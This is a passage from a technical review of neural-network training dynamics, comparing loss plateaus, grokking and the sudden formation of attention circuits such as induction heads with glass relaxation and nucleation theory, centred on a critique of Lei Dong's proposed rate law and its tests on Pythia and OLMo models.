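The logarithm applies to two-layer networks. With three layers, the growth rate itself depends on the size of the weights, d*x*/d*t* = *ax*², and the time to reach 1 is (1/*a*)(1/ε − 1). With the same *a* and ε as before, the wait is about 100,000 steps instead of 691, and halving ε doubles it. Waits can then differ widely between random seeds because the starting weights differ, but repeating a run from the same weights should give nearly the same wait. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this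 change from a logarithm to a power law and cites stepwise loss curves in several kinds of image-processing network. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody had yet proved that deep networks in general move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

### Progress that the loss does not show

If the parity task of Barak and colleagues uses three hidden positions in a string of 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess that includes only two of the three correct positions does no better than chance, so a network's score doesn't show when it is getting close.

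Averaged over many examples, the gradient is slightly different for weights attached to the hidden positions than for other weights. In a simple case that Barak and colleagues worked out, the difference shrinks as *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), where *n* is the length of the string and *k* the number of hidden positions. For 50 bits and three positions it is about 1/50, which is too small to detect from a single example but detectable over thousands. Each training step therefore strengthens the right weights a little, on average.

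They proved that this can produce a plateau without any noise. In their simplified network, each hidden position belongs to a separate block of inputs, and all the weights start at 1. With three hidden positions, the weight on each one grows as 1/(1 − *t*), in suitable units of time. It doubles after half the total time and reaches 10 after 90% of it. If a block has 100 inputs, the other 99 together make a random contribution of about 10, which is larger than the right one's for most of that time. The longer the string, the larger the share of training that the network spends with an error above 49%. The growth law is the same as for a three-layer network leaving a saddle, so these two causes can be two descriptions of one process.

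Barak and colleagues also found that they could detect the progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training. During the flat stretch, this change grew in a way that distinguished real learning from training on random answers.

Training several copies of a network is another way to test for hidden progress. If each copy had a constant chance of success per step, the first of ten would succeed, on average, in a tenth of the time a single copy takes. But the parity networks had no early successes, so extra copies would not produce this speed-up. Widening a single network did not speed up learning proportionally either, and the learning time levelled off at large widths.

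Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that for many real tasks, nobody may know which intermediate quantity to measure before a model has solved the task. When no progress measure is known, a flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence of a barrier.

### Few ways down, and the glass account of grokking

A network with many inputs may start almost at right angles to the direction it has to find. With *d* inputs, the overlap between a random direction and the correct one is typically about 1/√*d*, and the slope towards the correct direction can be smaller still. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) cites a result for learning a single direction from a stream of new examples. If the lowest-order term in the target function has degree *k*, with *k* at least 2, the number of examples needed grows roughly as *d*^(*k*−1). For *k* = 3,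 ten times as many inputs require about a hundred times as many examples. A plateau whose length grows as a power of the number of inputs is a sign that the nearly perpendicular start caused it.

A system faces an entropy barrier when it never has to climb in energy but must find one of very few ways down. Ritort's *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* studies a simple example with *N* particles in *N* boxes, where the energy falls each time a box becomes empty. As more boxes empty, the remaining ones hold more particles, so it takes longer for all the particles in one of them to leave by chance. Raising *N* from 5 to 20 made the time to reach the lowest energy about 23,000 times as long.

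The model also showed hysteresis when Ritort changed the temperature at a finite speed, so hysteresis in a network does not prove that the network had to climb a barrier in the loss. The model showed ageing too, in which a system changes more slowly the longer it has been waiting. A single barrier with a constant crossing rate would not cause ageing.

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked for an entropy barrier in grokking. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 67, then estimated how many parameter settings produce each combination of training loss and test accuracy. If there were a barrier, few settings would lie between those that only memorise the training examples and those that also solve new ones. They found no barrier in the two tasks that produced grokking. At low training loss, the settings that solve new examples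 outnumbered those that only memorise.

"Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?" concludes that grokking is not a first-order transition. It instead likens grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves. On this account, training lowers the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a memorising state. The gradients then become tiny, so the network drifts only slowly towards the more common states, which generalise.

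This result conflicts with Rubin and colleagues' account of grokking as a first-order transition, but the two groups studied different networks and tasks, and Rubin and colleagues calculated the favoured state after very long training, not the path towards it. The map made by Zhang and colleagues also has only two coordinates, loss and accuracy. Two sets of parameters can match on both and still lie far apart, so the map could miss a narrow passage between them. The result is evidence against a barrier that would show up in loss and accuracy, but it does not rule out every barrier.

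In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the weights moved during training on one of the same tasks. The distance moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 epochs, and another hundredfold by the end of training. The team also copied a network at different points in training and disturbed each copy slightly. Copies made later stayed more alike, which the team interprets as ageing. But copies whose weights have almost stopped moving will stay alike anyway, so this result adds little to the first measurement.

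When Chan and colleagues randomly swapped pairs of weights within a layer, the delay before the networks solved new examples fell from about 3,000 epochs to 650. Adding strong random noise had a similar effect. Such a speed-up would occur whether a network behaves like a glass or has to cross a barrier. The networks trained without swaps or added noise distinguish the two explanations. Each training step used all the training examples, which removes gradient noise, and these networks still improved after a long delay. Gradient noise therefore cannot have pushed them over a barrier, at least in that experiment.

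## A nucleation rate law proposed for language models

A network may also stay on a plateau because a capability needs several parts that are useless until all of them are in place. Lei Dong, an independent researcher, builds a rate law on this idea in *The Kinetics of Training* (July 2026) and tests it on small artificial tasks and on public language models. Dong cites Jonas Hallgren's *have you tried thinking about it as crystals* (2025) as an earlier, qualitative version of the comparison.

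Many of the tests on language models concern induction, the ability to predict token B after token A when A B appeared earlier in the text. Models do this with the two kinds of attention head from the repetition test on the Pythia models. One kind records which token came just before each position, and the other uses these records to find the earlier A and copy the token that followed it.

### The rate equation

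Dong's law for the rate at which a circuit forms is

rate = *N* × ν × σ(*c*) × e^(−β*K*) − *D*.

| Factor | In a network | Counterpart in a vapour |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, sites | Attention heads still free to take on a new part | Places where a cluster can start |
| ν, attempts | How often training produces a new arrangement | How often molecules join a cluster |
| σ(*c*), supersaturation | A drive that rises with *c*, the share of the training data that exercises the capability | Supersaturation *S* |
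| e^(−β*K*), barrier | The chance that *K* parts line up in the same attempt | exp(−Δ*G*\*/*kT*) |
| *D*, destruction | How fast training breaks the circuit up again | Clusters dissolving |

The exponential comes from multiplying independent probabilities. Suppose that in any attempt each part falls into place with probability e^(−β), independently of the others. The probability that all *K* parts do so together is then e^(−β*K*). If β is 2.4, one part falls into place in about 1 attempt in 11, two together in 1 in 121, and three together in 1 in 1,340.

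Supersaturation appears in a different place in this formula than in the classical formula. In a vapour, raising *S* lowers the barrier and shrinks the critical nucleus, so the rate rises steeply. In Dong's law, better data increase a factor outside the exponential and leave *K* unchanged.

### Waiting for the missing parts

Dong tested whether the wait depends on the size of the whole circuit or only on the parts still missing. He trained small networks on a task whose answer depended on *K* earlier tokens, where using all but one of them was no better than guessing. The circuits had two to five parts, some of which had been built in an earlier stage of training. Each combination of total and finished parts was run with 8 to 16 random seeds.

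Networks that lacked three parts took a median of 4,550 steps when the full circuit had three parts, 6,225 when it had four, and 5,412 when it had five. The four- and five-part circuits therefore took 1.37 and 1.19 times as long as the three-part circuit. When the networks started with no parts, the wait grew about 13-fold as circuits became larger.

This is evidence against a barrier set by the size of the whole structure, because five-part circuits would then have taken longest. It also differs from droplet growth, which gets easier as the droplet gets larger. In water vapour at *S* = 4, the first 30 molecules account for 39 *kT* of the barrier and the next 35 for only 6 *kT*. In Dong's experiment, the delay caused by the missing parts hardly depended on how many others were in place.

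However, the medians are rough. Their 95% intervals all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so Dong could have missed a fairly large effect of total size. Dong also had to adjust the training for some combinations, because the practice material that kept finished parts from decaying interfered with circuits that had one part built. After these adjustments, circuits missing fewer parts still differed by a factor of up to 1.86.

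The experiment is weaker evidence for the exponential itself. In the same kind of task, Dong elsewhere found that one added part lengthened the wait at least 11-fold, so a 13-fold rise over several parts is much too small. Dong attributes this to the short text that the networks searched, which had only five positions. A five-part circuit used all of them, leaving no wrong ones to choose. With six positions, an extra part multiplied the wait by 3.9 instead of 2.1. With seven or more, the networks ran out of training time.

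An exponential, a power law and a straight line all fitted the direct measurements with two to four parts about equally well. Dong therefore relies on the derivation and on earlier results for tasks like the hidden-position problem of Barak and colleagues, where the amount of training needed also rises exponentially with the number of positions. But repeated runs of that problem from the same starting weights took nearly the same time, so this exponential growth does not require random attempts.

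### Random waits, and a shortcut that spoiled an estimate

Dong tested whether success came from random attempts by training 60 networks at each of several settings and measuring how long each took to succeed. A shape parameter of 1 means these waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and a larger value means they are more regular. In an easy setting, the parameter was about 220 and the waiting times varied by only 7%. In the two hardest settings, it fell to 1.2 and 1.3, after Dong allowed for a minimum time before any network could succeed.

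In a hard setting, networks with twice as many heads learned about 2.4 times as fast. This is close to the factor of two that nucleation theory predicts, since doubling the volume of a vapour halves the average wait. In easy settings, extra heads made no difference. So the random waits and the dependence on the number of sites both appeared only when the barrier was high.

The hard settings were a different task from the one Dong had planned. At certain positions, the networks had to output the sum of the previous *K* tokens. When two such positions came in a row, the networks could use a shortcut for the second sum. For example, with *K* = 3, the tokens 1, 2 and 4 give 7, and the next answer is 2 + 4 + 7 = 13. The networks could also get 13 by doubling the last token and subtracting the first, since 2 × 7 − 1 = 13. This rule needs only two tokens, however large *K* is.

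Dong found the shortcut by testing positions where the two rules give different answers. Networks had learned the true sum for *K* = 2 and the shortcut for *K* = 3 and above. The median learning times confirmed this, at 300 steps for two parts and 1,738 for three, but only 962 for six. Dong withdrew an estimate of the barrier per part, β = 1.75, because it compared the true sum with the shortcut. That number still appears in a figure caption as evidence that barriers are additive.

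The waits are still exponential after this correction, but it is uncertain how many parts caused them and whether the randomness came from the starting weights or the order of the data.

### Removing one part

Dong next tested whether circuits in real language models give all-or-nothing results, using five saved copies each of Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each of seven capabilities, including induction, counting and matching a verb to its subject, Dong removed one attention head at a time to find any that the capability required.

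In 32 combinations the model had the capability and at least two heads were necessary. (Dong reports 120 combinations in all, although the numbers given multiply to 105.) Removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing another head chosen at random left 100%. If each of *K* parts contributed an equal share, removing one would leave 1 − 1/*K* of the capability, or between 50% and 83% for the circuits in this test. All 32 results fell below the value predicted by equal shares. Ten failed a stricter standard that Dong had set in advance, mostly because 25% to 48% of the capability remained.

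The method partly determines the result. A head counted as a part only if removing it did more damage than a set threshold, so heads that contributed small, equal amounts would tend to be excluded. The 32 combinations also include the same capability at several points in one training run, which makes the agreement look stronger than it would with 32 independent circuits.

A circuit that fails when one part is missing can still form without crossing a barrier. For example, a two-layer linear network learns without a barrier, even though removing either layer destroys its output completely.

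The count also depends on when in training a researcher makes it. In copies of the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models saved late in training, Dong found no head whose removal alone damaged copying, because other heads could do the same work. The heads in a circuit also change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Only about a third of the heads that belonged to either the early or the final circuit belonged to both. Dong therefore sensibly counts parts soon after a capability appears, but *K* still depends on that timing and is not a fixed property of the capability.

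### A minimum share of the data

To test the driving force, Dong took Pythia models that did not yet have a capability and varied the share of training data that exercised it. The 70-million-parameter model acquired the capability in none of 12 runs at shares up to 26%, but in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. In another ten runs, Dong raised the share above this floor at a chosen step, and the capability appeared afterward each time. The floor was lower in larger models, at about 20% with 160 million parameters and 17% with 410 million.

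A floor like this could be a true limit, or it could be the point where the wait becomes longer than the experiment. Dong argues for a true limit because the capability never appeared at a share of 20%, even with eight times as many examples per step. That test is too weak to decide between the two, because an eightfold increase can be far too small to matter when the wait is very long. In water vapour at *S* = 2.5, for example, a droplet takes an average of 300 billion years to form in a cubic centimetre, so watching eight times as much vapour would still not be enough to see one.

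Better evidence comes from the artificial task. Dong let a circuit form and then reduced the share of data that required it. The circuit survived in all eight runs at a share of 2%, in five at 0.5%, in two at 0.1% and in none at zero. New circuits also formed unreliably at about 0.5%, and one later dissolved. A long waiting time could explain why a circuit fails to form, but not why an existing circuit disappears.

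Dong's theory of the floor uses a quantity φ that runs from 0, when the parts are not aligned, to 1, when all are in place. It changes as

dφ/d*t* = *cG*(φ) − *r*φ.

The first term is the growth caused by relevant data, and the second is the pull of everything else the network is learning. Near φ = 0, *G* is much smaller than φ because each part contributes little without the others. *G* returns to zero at φ = 1, where the model is already right and the data cause no further change.

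Suppose, for example, that *G* = φ²(1 − φ) and *r* = 0.05. Growth and decay balance when *c*φ(1 − φ) = 0.05. Since φ(1 − φ) is never more than 1/4, this is impossible for *c* below 0.2, and any partly formed circuit shrinks. At *c* = 0.25, they balance at φ values of about 0.28 and 0.72. A circuit that starts below 0.28 shrinks, and one that starts between the two values grows towards 0.72, where it is stable. The lower, unstable point therefore acts as a critical size. At *c* = 0.5 it falls to about 0.11, just as a stronger driving force shrinks the critical nucleus of a droplet.

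This is the closest match with nucleation in Dong's work, but the floor is where the formed state begins to exist, like the point at which a second valley first appears in a free-energy curve. At a supersaturation of 1, by contrast, the two states are equally stable. The two parts of the theory also describe the barrier differently, because the critical size changes with the data in the equation, while *K* is fixed in the rate law.

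The waits just above the floor are less like nucleation. Dong finds that they grow as (*c* − *c*₀)^−0.62, where *c*₀ is the floor, and calls this the driving-force law of nucleation. Halving the distance to the floor then lengthens the wait by only 54%, whereas raising *S* from 3 to 4 in the water example multiplied the nucleation rate by nearly 10¹². The slope of the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of *c* also does not give the number of parts. With a floor of 27%, the slope is about 6 at a share of 30% and 1.3 at 50%, but Dong counts two parts for induction at both shares.

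Dong concludes that the driving force is better measured by the useful examples' share of the gradient, relative to other material that the network still has to learn, than by their share of the data. In the artificial task, Dong diluted the useful examples with three kinds of filler. Random tokens had no effect over an eightfold dilution. A single copying task, which the network learned in about 100 steps, had a small effect. Only a set of 24 copying tasks, more than the network had heads to handle, produced a floor.

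### Sites that run out

Dong also delayed the change in the data. The 70-million-parameter model took about 500 steps to acquire the capability with no delay and about 1,100 after a delay of 600 or 1,200 steps. After a delay of 3,600 steps, the model had still not acquired the capability 4,400 steps later. The loss on separate text fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63 during the delay, with no sign of the problem.

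According to Dong, the heads had become committed to other patterns, leaving too few sites. A repair experiment supports this. When Dong gave new random values to the weights that determine where the heads attend, the capability appeared in six of six runs. It appeared in none of six when Dong did the same to the weights that determine what the heads pass on, and it did not appear when the network was left alone. A much larger share of relevant data, above about 70%, could also revive the capability.

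A vapour's chance of condensing stays the same over time, but these networks' chance of success falls. The waiting times in ordinary training would therefore be exponential only if the supply of free heads changed slowly. Dong first assumed that each free head had a constant chance of being taken, but dropped this assumption because it predicted 0.003 free heads at the end of one test, when the network still had five.

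### Dating induction from its first part

The law has its most practical use in forecasting. The head that attends to the previous token appears before the complete induction circuit, and Dong calls it the precursor. If a single part forms at a rate proportional to e^(−β) and a complete circuit at a rate proportional to e^(−β*K*), the ratio of their average waits is

e^(β(*K* − 1)).

In five Pythia models, induction appeared 1.241 times as late as the precursor. Dong then fixed this ratio and used it to forecast when induction would appear in six other models, five trained on text with duplicates removed and one with 1 billion parameters. The median error was 5%, and all six forecasts fell within the 25% margin that Dong had set beforehand. In OLMo-1B, a model from another family, the ratio was 1.244.

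The margin was so wide that a forecast of induction appearing at the same moment as its precursor would also have passed, despite being about 19% off. The median error of 5% is more impressive, but it depends on estimating both times between saved copies. Xu finds that both kinds of head form within roughly the first 2% of training in Pythia 1B, or before about step 3,000. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the public copies come at step 512, step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. If the precursor appears at step 1,000, induction should follow at step 1,241, but the next saved copy is at step 2,000.

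A simpler rival needs no precursor. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the step at which induction heads begin to form as

*U* = e^13.26/(*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62),

where *B* is the number of sequences per training step and *C* the length of each sequence in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed onsets, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the onset varied little between three random seeds.

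All the Pythia models use the same *B* and *C*, so the formula gives the same onset for all of them, at about step 400. If that is nearly right, the average onset in the first five models could be used to forecast when induction appears in the six held-out models. Dong compared the precursor with 200 random heads, which gave errors of 42.5% in that test, against 8.7% for the precursor. Predicting the same step for every model would be a harder baseline to beat.

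The OLMo result has a similar weakness. Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because its first public copy, saved after about 4 billion training tokens, probably comes after induction heads have formed. Xu applied a different test to a version of OLMo with earlier copies and first detected an induction circuit at 23 billion tokens. Because the two definitions place the onset so far apart, the agreement between 1.241 and 1.244 may be partly coincidence.

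Even if the forecasts hold up, their accuracy is evidence against random waiting. If the wait for induction were exponential, only about 4% of waits would fall within 5% of the average, so even a forecaster who knew the average exactly would rarely be that close. If only the time between the precursor and induction were random, the median error would be about 13%. Errors as small as Dong's suggest that the second head develops at a fairly regular pace once the first is present.

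The size of β also suggests that the barriers are low. Dong obtains a value of about 0.23 from two tasks: induction, which has two parts, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to, which has four by Dong's count. At that value, each part would line up in 79% of attempts, and a four-part circuit would have a barrier of 0.92, compared with 45 in the same units for water vapour at *S* = 4. In Dong's experiments, waits are nearly regular when barriers are low, so the Pythia results probably belong to that regime, although Dong places real circuits among those with high barriers.

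The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the experiment on missing parts. Once the precursor exists, induction lacks only one part. If that part is as hard to form as the precursor and is attempted at the same rate, as the forecast assumes, it should take about as long to appear. Induction would then appear about twice as late as its precursor, not 1.24 times as late.

Dong presents the forecasts as a counterexample to the conclusion of Lavie and colleagues that copying with softmax attention gives no warning, but the head they studied is the precursor itself, and Dong's forecast gives no warning of that head because it starts when the head appears. Their conclusion also did not cover changes within a single run, which Dong follows. The forecasts do not rule out random timing between runs either, because the precursor could appear at a random step and induction could still follow it regularly.

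### No training setting acts as a temperature

Dong tested six training settings and found that none supplies noise as uniform as that from heat: the noise from small batches, the learning rate, the batch size, weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off part of the network during training) and combinations of these. Dropout noise, for example, was 72 times as strong in one state of the network as in another. A higher learning rate made everything happen faster but did not help networks cross the barrier, which contradicts the Arrhenius account of Ersoy and Wiesner.

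Dong then added small random changes of equal strength to all the weights, a kind of noise that does pass the test. In the artificial task, a moderate amount of this noise made three-part circuits form sooner but did not help two-part ones. Over a range of noise strengths, existing circuits survived but new ones could not form, a form of hysteresis. In Pythia, the head that attends to the previous token survived five to six times as much noise as the induction head.

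These experiments show that a network can be given something like a temperature, but ordinary training lacks one. Without a temperature, the factor e^(−β*K*) is a probability of coincidence instead of a Boltzmann factor, and it is unrelated to any surface or volume. The same kind of law applies to opening a combination lock by trying settings at random. The waiting time is exponentially distributed, each extra wheel multiplies the average wait by the same factor, and doubling the number of people trying identical locks halves the average time until the first one opens. Wheels already in the right position don't add to the wait, as in the experiment on missing parts.

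A lock has no fragment that grows by itself once it is large enough. Dong's equation for φ predicts such a fragment, but the partly formed circuits that Dong saw dissolving were below the floor, where the equation predicts that all of them dissolve. A direct test would be to start circuits at different values of φ above the floor and check whether those below the unstable point shrink and those above it grow.

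### How far the evidence reaches

The largest model in Dong's tests has 1.4 billion parameters, and all the public models come from two families, Pythia and OLMo. Many comparisons are based on two, three or five runs. On OLMo-1B, for instance, the capability appeared in both runs with changed data and in neither run with unchanged data.

The method did not work for some capabilities. The ability to work out which person a sentence refers to never appeared when Dong continued training a model on new data. Dong also could not prevent models from learning to compare numbers, because ordinary text already gave them enough practice. Dong tried four times to show that strengthening the precursor makes induction appear sooner, but the results were unclear because other heads could take the precursor's place.

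Dong also combined the separately fitted factors to predict the results of three new experiments. The errors were 8.4%, 1.3% and 112%, with the largest near the floor. Dong argues that, under the theory, the factors should stop being independent there. That may explain why the formula fails near the floor, but it doesn't predict the waiting time.

The nucleation interpretation also depends on an assumption that Dong says nobody can yet prove for language models. Before training reaches the new state, it has to explore the region around the old one thoroughly enough that its starting point no longer affects when it leaves. Otherwise the attempts are not independent, and the waiting times need not be exponential. Repeating the hard settings from the same starting weights, with the data in a new order each time, would test this.

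## Whether model scale acts as supersaturation, volume or neither

Supersaturation is a ratio, so ten litres of a vapour are no more supersaturated than one litre of the same vapour. The number of parameters is an amount, so a larger model seems to resemble a larger container rather than a denser vapour. But extra parameters could also change how much a capability lowers the loss compared with other things the network could learn, in which case scale would act on the driving force.

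The table pairs each quantity in nucleation theory with its likeliest counterpart in a network.

| Nucleation quantity | Proposed counterpart | How to measure it | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Places where a circuit can form, such as free attention heads | Add heads without changing the data, and time many runs | In small networks |
| Driving force | Share of the training data that exercises the capability | Vary the share at one model size | Yes, but not in the same units as a barrier |
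| Surface energy | Extra loss where finished parts of a circuit meet unfinished ones | Insert finished pieces of several sizes and measure the loss | No |
| Critical size | Smallest piece that further training completes instead of erasing | Insert pieces of several sizes and resume training | No |
| Barrier | Loss or free energy at the pass between two states | Calculate it, or infer it from waiting times | Only for very simple networks |
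| Temperature | Noise in training | Check that the noise is equally strong in every state | Yes, and ordinary training noise fails |
| Nucleation rate | Chance per step that a run acquires the capability | Record when many runs succeed | For artificial tasks |

### How wide a threshold should be

Volume and driving force predict very different curves of success against size. Suppose again that each run has a constant chance λ of success per step, so that a share 1 − exp(−λ*T*) of runs succeed within *T* steps. λ*T* is 0.105 when 10% of runs succeed and 2.30 when 90% do, so going from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold rise in λ.

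Because the nucleation rate is proportional to volume, a container would have to be 22 times as large to raise the chance of nucleation in a fixed time from 10% to 90%. In water vapour at *S* = 4, where each 1% increase in supersaturation nearly doubles the rate, an increase of about 5% is enough. Developers rarely train models whose sizes differ by less than a factor of two. If scale acted like supersaturation in water vapour, success would usually jump from almost never to almost always between neighbouring model sizes. If it acted like volume, several sizes would show a mixture of successes and failures.

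The clearest case of scale acting as volume is the parity problem with hidden positions. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) describe a wide network as a parallel search by its neurons. They gave their networks a limited set of examples to reuse, whereas Barak and colleagues had mostly studied an unlimited supply.

Suppose each neuron starts with strong connections to *s* of the *n* inputs, chosen at random. The chance that these include all *k* hidden positions is roughly (*s*/*n*)ᵏ, or about 1% for two hidden positions and connections to 10 of 100 inputs. A neuron this lucky can find the right inputs from far fewer examples. If a share *q* of neurons are lucky, a network of *N* neurons contains at least one with probability

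1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−*qN*).

This is the formula for nucleation in a container, with the number of neurons as the volume. But the randomness comes from the starting weights, so the neurons are more like fixed nucleation sites on dust particles than random events in a vapour.

Edelman and colleagues varied network width from 10 to 100,000 neurons in roughly threefold steps, with 50 runs at each setting. Wider networks succeeded more often, and at some dataset sizes the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. A pure volume effect can produce this rise, but only gradually. With 50 runs, an observed rate of 0% is unlikely if the true rate is above 6%, and an observed rate of 100% is unlikely if the true rate is below 94%. Going from 6% to 94% takes about 45 times the volume, or three to four steps in width, so a rise within one or two steps would be too steep for volume alone to explain.

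*The Kinetics of Training* supplies more direct evidence that attention heads can act as volume. Dong took Pythia models that had trained too long on other text to learn induction. Doubling the share of useful data helped none of three models learn it, but adding pairs of untrained heads, one in each of two layers, helped some. Each pair had about a 15% chance of success, and the results were consistent with the pairs succeeding independently. At that rate, it would take 14 pairs to reach a 90% chance. Adding heads to only one layer failed in all six attempts, so a site here is a pair of heads. If any head in one layer can pair with any head in the other, the number of sites grows with the square of the number of heads, and the 22-fold rise needs only 4.7 times as many heads.

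Other published success rates rise too steeply with model size for volume alone to explain. On the counting task of Zhao and colleagues, about 75% of two-layer networks succeeded. If the second layer only doubled the volume, half of the one-layer networks should have succeeded too, but none of 250 did. Even if their true success rate were 1%, which this result cannot rule out, the second layer would have raised the nucleation rate more than 100-fold. The task may need one layer to use what another has computed, as induction does, which would leave a one-layer network with no site for nucleation. This explanation is likelier than a stronger driving force.

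Extra volume also cannot make success rarer, yet adding heads to four-layer networks at first did so on the same task.

The addition task fits volume better, at least above the minimum size. If scale acted only as volume, a sixfold increase from 2 heads per layer to 12 would raise a success rate of 20% to 74%. Zhao and colleagues found a gradual rise, with some runs still failing at the largest sizes. If scale acted as a driving force as steep as the one in water, the failures would have disappeared almost at once. But their wider networks also had longer internal vectors, so the number of heads was not the only thing that changed.

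The Pythia models allow a rough check of whether attention heads act as the volume, because their number of heads does not always rise with their number of parameters. The models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters have 48, 144 and 384 heads, but the one with 1 billion has only 128. Dong measured how many training steps each model needed before it could apply arbitrary labels after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The 160-million model needed about 12,400 steps, the 410-million model 3,933 and the 1-billion model 3,822. If heads were the volume, the 1-billion model should have needed about as many steps as the 160-million one.

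The 70-million-parameter model never acquired the capability in 143,000 steps. If the number of heads acted as volume, having a third as many should have tripled the average wait to about 37,000 steps. An exponentially distributed wait with that average would exceed 143,000 steps only 2% of the time. With so few models this proves little, but neither comparison supports treating the number of heads as volume for this capability.

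### Data as the driving force

The share of the training data that exercises a capability is a more natural counterpart of supersaturation, because both are ratios. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) varied such a share directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models with the Pythia architecture on these mixtures and tested how many of the biographical facts each model could complete.

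With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million parameters scored near zero until the biographies made up more than about 30% of the text, then improved steadily. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies scored near zero at shares up to 30%, but it scored 80% at a share of 40%. With the share fixed and the model size varied, scores also stayed near zero up to some size, then rose quickly above 60%. The loss showed the same thresholds, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

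Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by competition for limited capacity. Suppose an ideal model can store *M* bits of information and divides them between web text and biographies to make its average loss as low as possible. The loss on web text is *C* + *AM*₂^−α when the model spends *M*₂ bits on it. Each further bit helps less than the last, lowering the average loss by

(1 − *c*)α*AM*₂^(−α−1),

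where *c* is the biographies' share of the data. A bit spent on biographies always lowers the average loss by the same amount, *cp*, where *p* is how often each fact appears within the biographies. While *M* is small, every bit is worth more on web text, and the best model stores no biographies at all. It starts to store them when *M* reaches

*M*₀ = ((1 − *c*)α*A*/*cp*)^(1/(α+1)),

and all further capacity then goes to the biographies until it has stored every fact.

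With the smooth power law above, the number of stored facts grows continuously from zero, in proportion to *M* − *M*₀, although Gu and colleagues say that the best division of capacity can change discontinuously. The continuous transition can still look very abrupt. If the biographies take a tenth as much capacity as *M*₀, an 8% increase in model size raises the share of facts stored from 10% to 90%. This is nearly as sharp as condensation in the water example, but it involves no barrier, waiting time or nucleus. A narrow threshold in model size is therefore evidence against scale acting as volume, but it isn't evidence for nucleation.

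A larger model has already used its most valuable bits on web text, so the next bit is worth less there. This is how the larger model helps here, rather than by offering more places to start. The nearest physical parallel is cooling a salt solution. The amount of salt stays the same, but less of it can remain dissolved, so the supersaturation rises. In this sense, the number of parameters can act on the driving force even though it is an amount.

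The formula also predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall with model size *M* as *M*^−(α+1). To test this, the team first measured α separately, from the loss on web text alone, and got 0.283, which gives an exponent of 1.283. It then trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies and found an exponent of 1.152, so doubling a model's size lowered the threshold frequency by a factor of about 2.2. The threshold also generally fell as a power of model size in three families of public models, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, with Wikipedia page views used to estimate how often a fact appears.

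How often each fact appears matters more than the total amount of text about facts. When the team kept only a quarter of the biographies but gave them the same share of the training text, the 410-million-parameter model's score on the complete set rose from near zero to 23.5%, which means it had learned nearly all the remaining facts. Keeping 56.25% of the biographies gave a score of 39.8%, or about 71% of the remaining facts. Keeping 62.5% gave a score near zero, although each biography appeared only 10% less often. The narrowness of this frequency threshold is close to the 5% width for supersaturation in water, but competition for capacity can also produce a threshold this narrow.

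Longer training does not easily distinguish the two explanations. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. On the capacity account, the model was already in its best state, so more training would not help. But a very long wait would look the same, as it does in water vapour at *S* = 2. At shares below 40%, the time needed to learn the biographies appeared to grow faster than exponentially as the share fell. Classical nucleation theory also predicts this, since the logarithm of the waiting time grows as 1/(ln *S*)².

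A test analogous to adding a seed crystal would distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could train a model until it knows the biographies, then continue training with their share of the data just below the threshold. The model should forget the biographies if not knowing them is the best state for a model of its size, but retain them if only a barrier had stopped it from learning them.

Dong argues that the floor he found in Pythia reflects a limit on the rate of formation, not capacity allocation. The effect of model size gives him some support. His floor fell by a factor of about 1.6 between 70 and 410 million parameters, whereas the exponents that Gu and colleagues measured and predicted would lower a threshold frequency about eight- to tenfold over the same range. But Dong studied a circuit and Gu and colleagues studied separate facts, so the same formula need not apply to both.

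More data does not always help, though it should if data acted as a driving force. In the parity experiments of Edelman and colleagues, some networks succeeded with a moderate number of examples, failed with more, and succeeded again with many more.

### Why a critical size needs neighbours

A droplet has a critical size because the cost of its surface grows more slowly than the gain from its volume. In general, suppose a cluster of *n* parts costs *an*ˢ and gains *bn*. Its free energy peaks at

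*n*\* = (*sa*/*b*)^(1/(1−*s*)), for *s* between 0 and 1.

For a droplet, *s* is 2/3, because molecules attract only their near neighbours and only those at the surface touch the vapour. For a flat patch, *s* is 1/2. If *s* is 1, the formula gives no critical size, because the terms that raise and lower the free energy both grow in proportion to the cluster's size. Either the free energy falls from the start and the cluster grows, or it keeps rising until the cluster fills a large part of the system.

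In a mean-field model a cluster has no interior, so the barrier depends on the fraction of the whole system that has changed. If the curve used earlier to explain first-order transitions gives the free energy per part in units of *kT*, the hump at the transition point, *r* = 1, is 2/27 *kT* per part. The barrier is then about 7 *kT* for 100 parts and 74 *kT* for 1,000. If the system can cross a barrier of 30 *kT* in the time available, 1,000 parts will change state at *r* = 0.66, 10,000 parts at 0.22, and 100,000 at 0.07. Larger systems therefore get closer to the spinodal, at *r* = 0, before they change.

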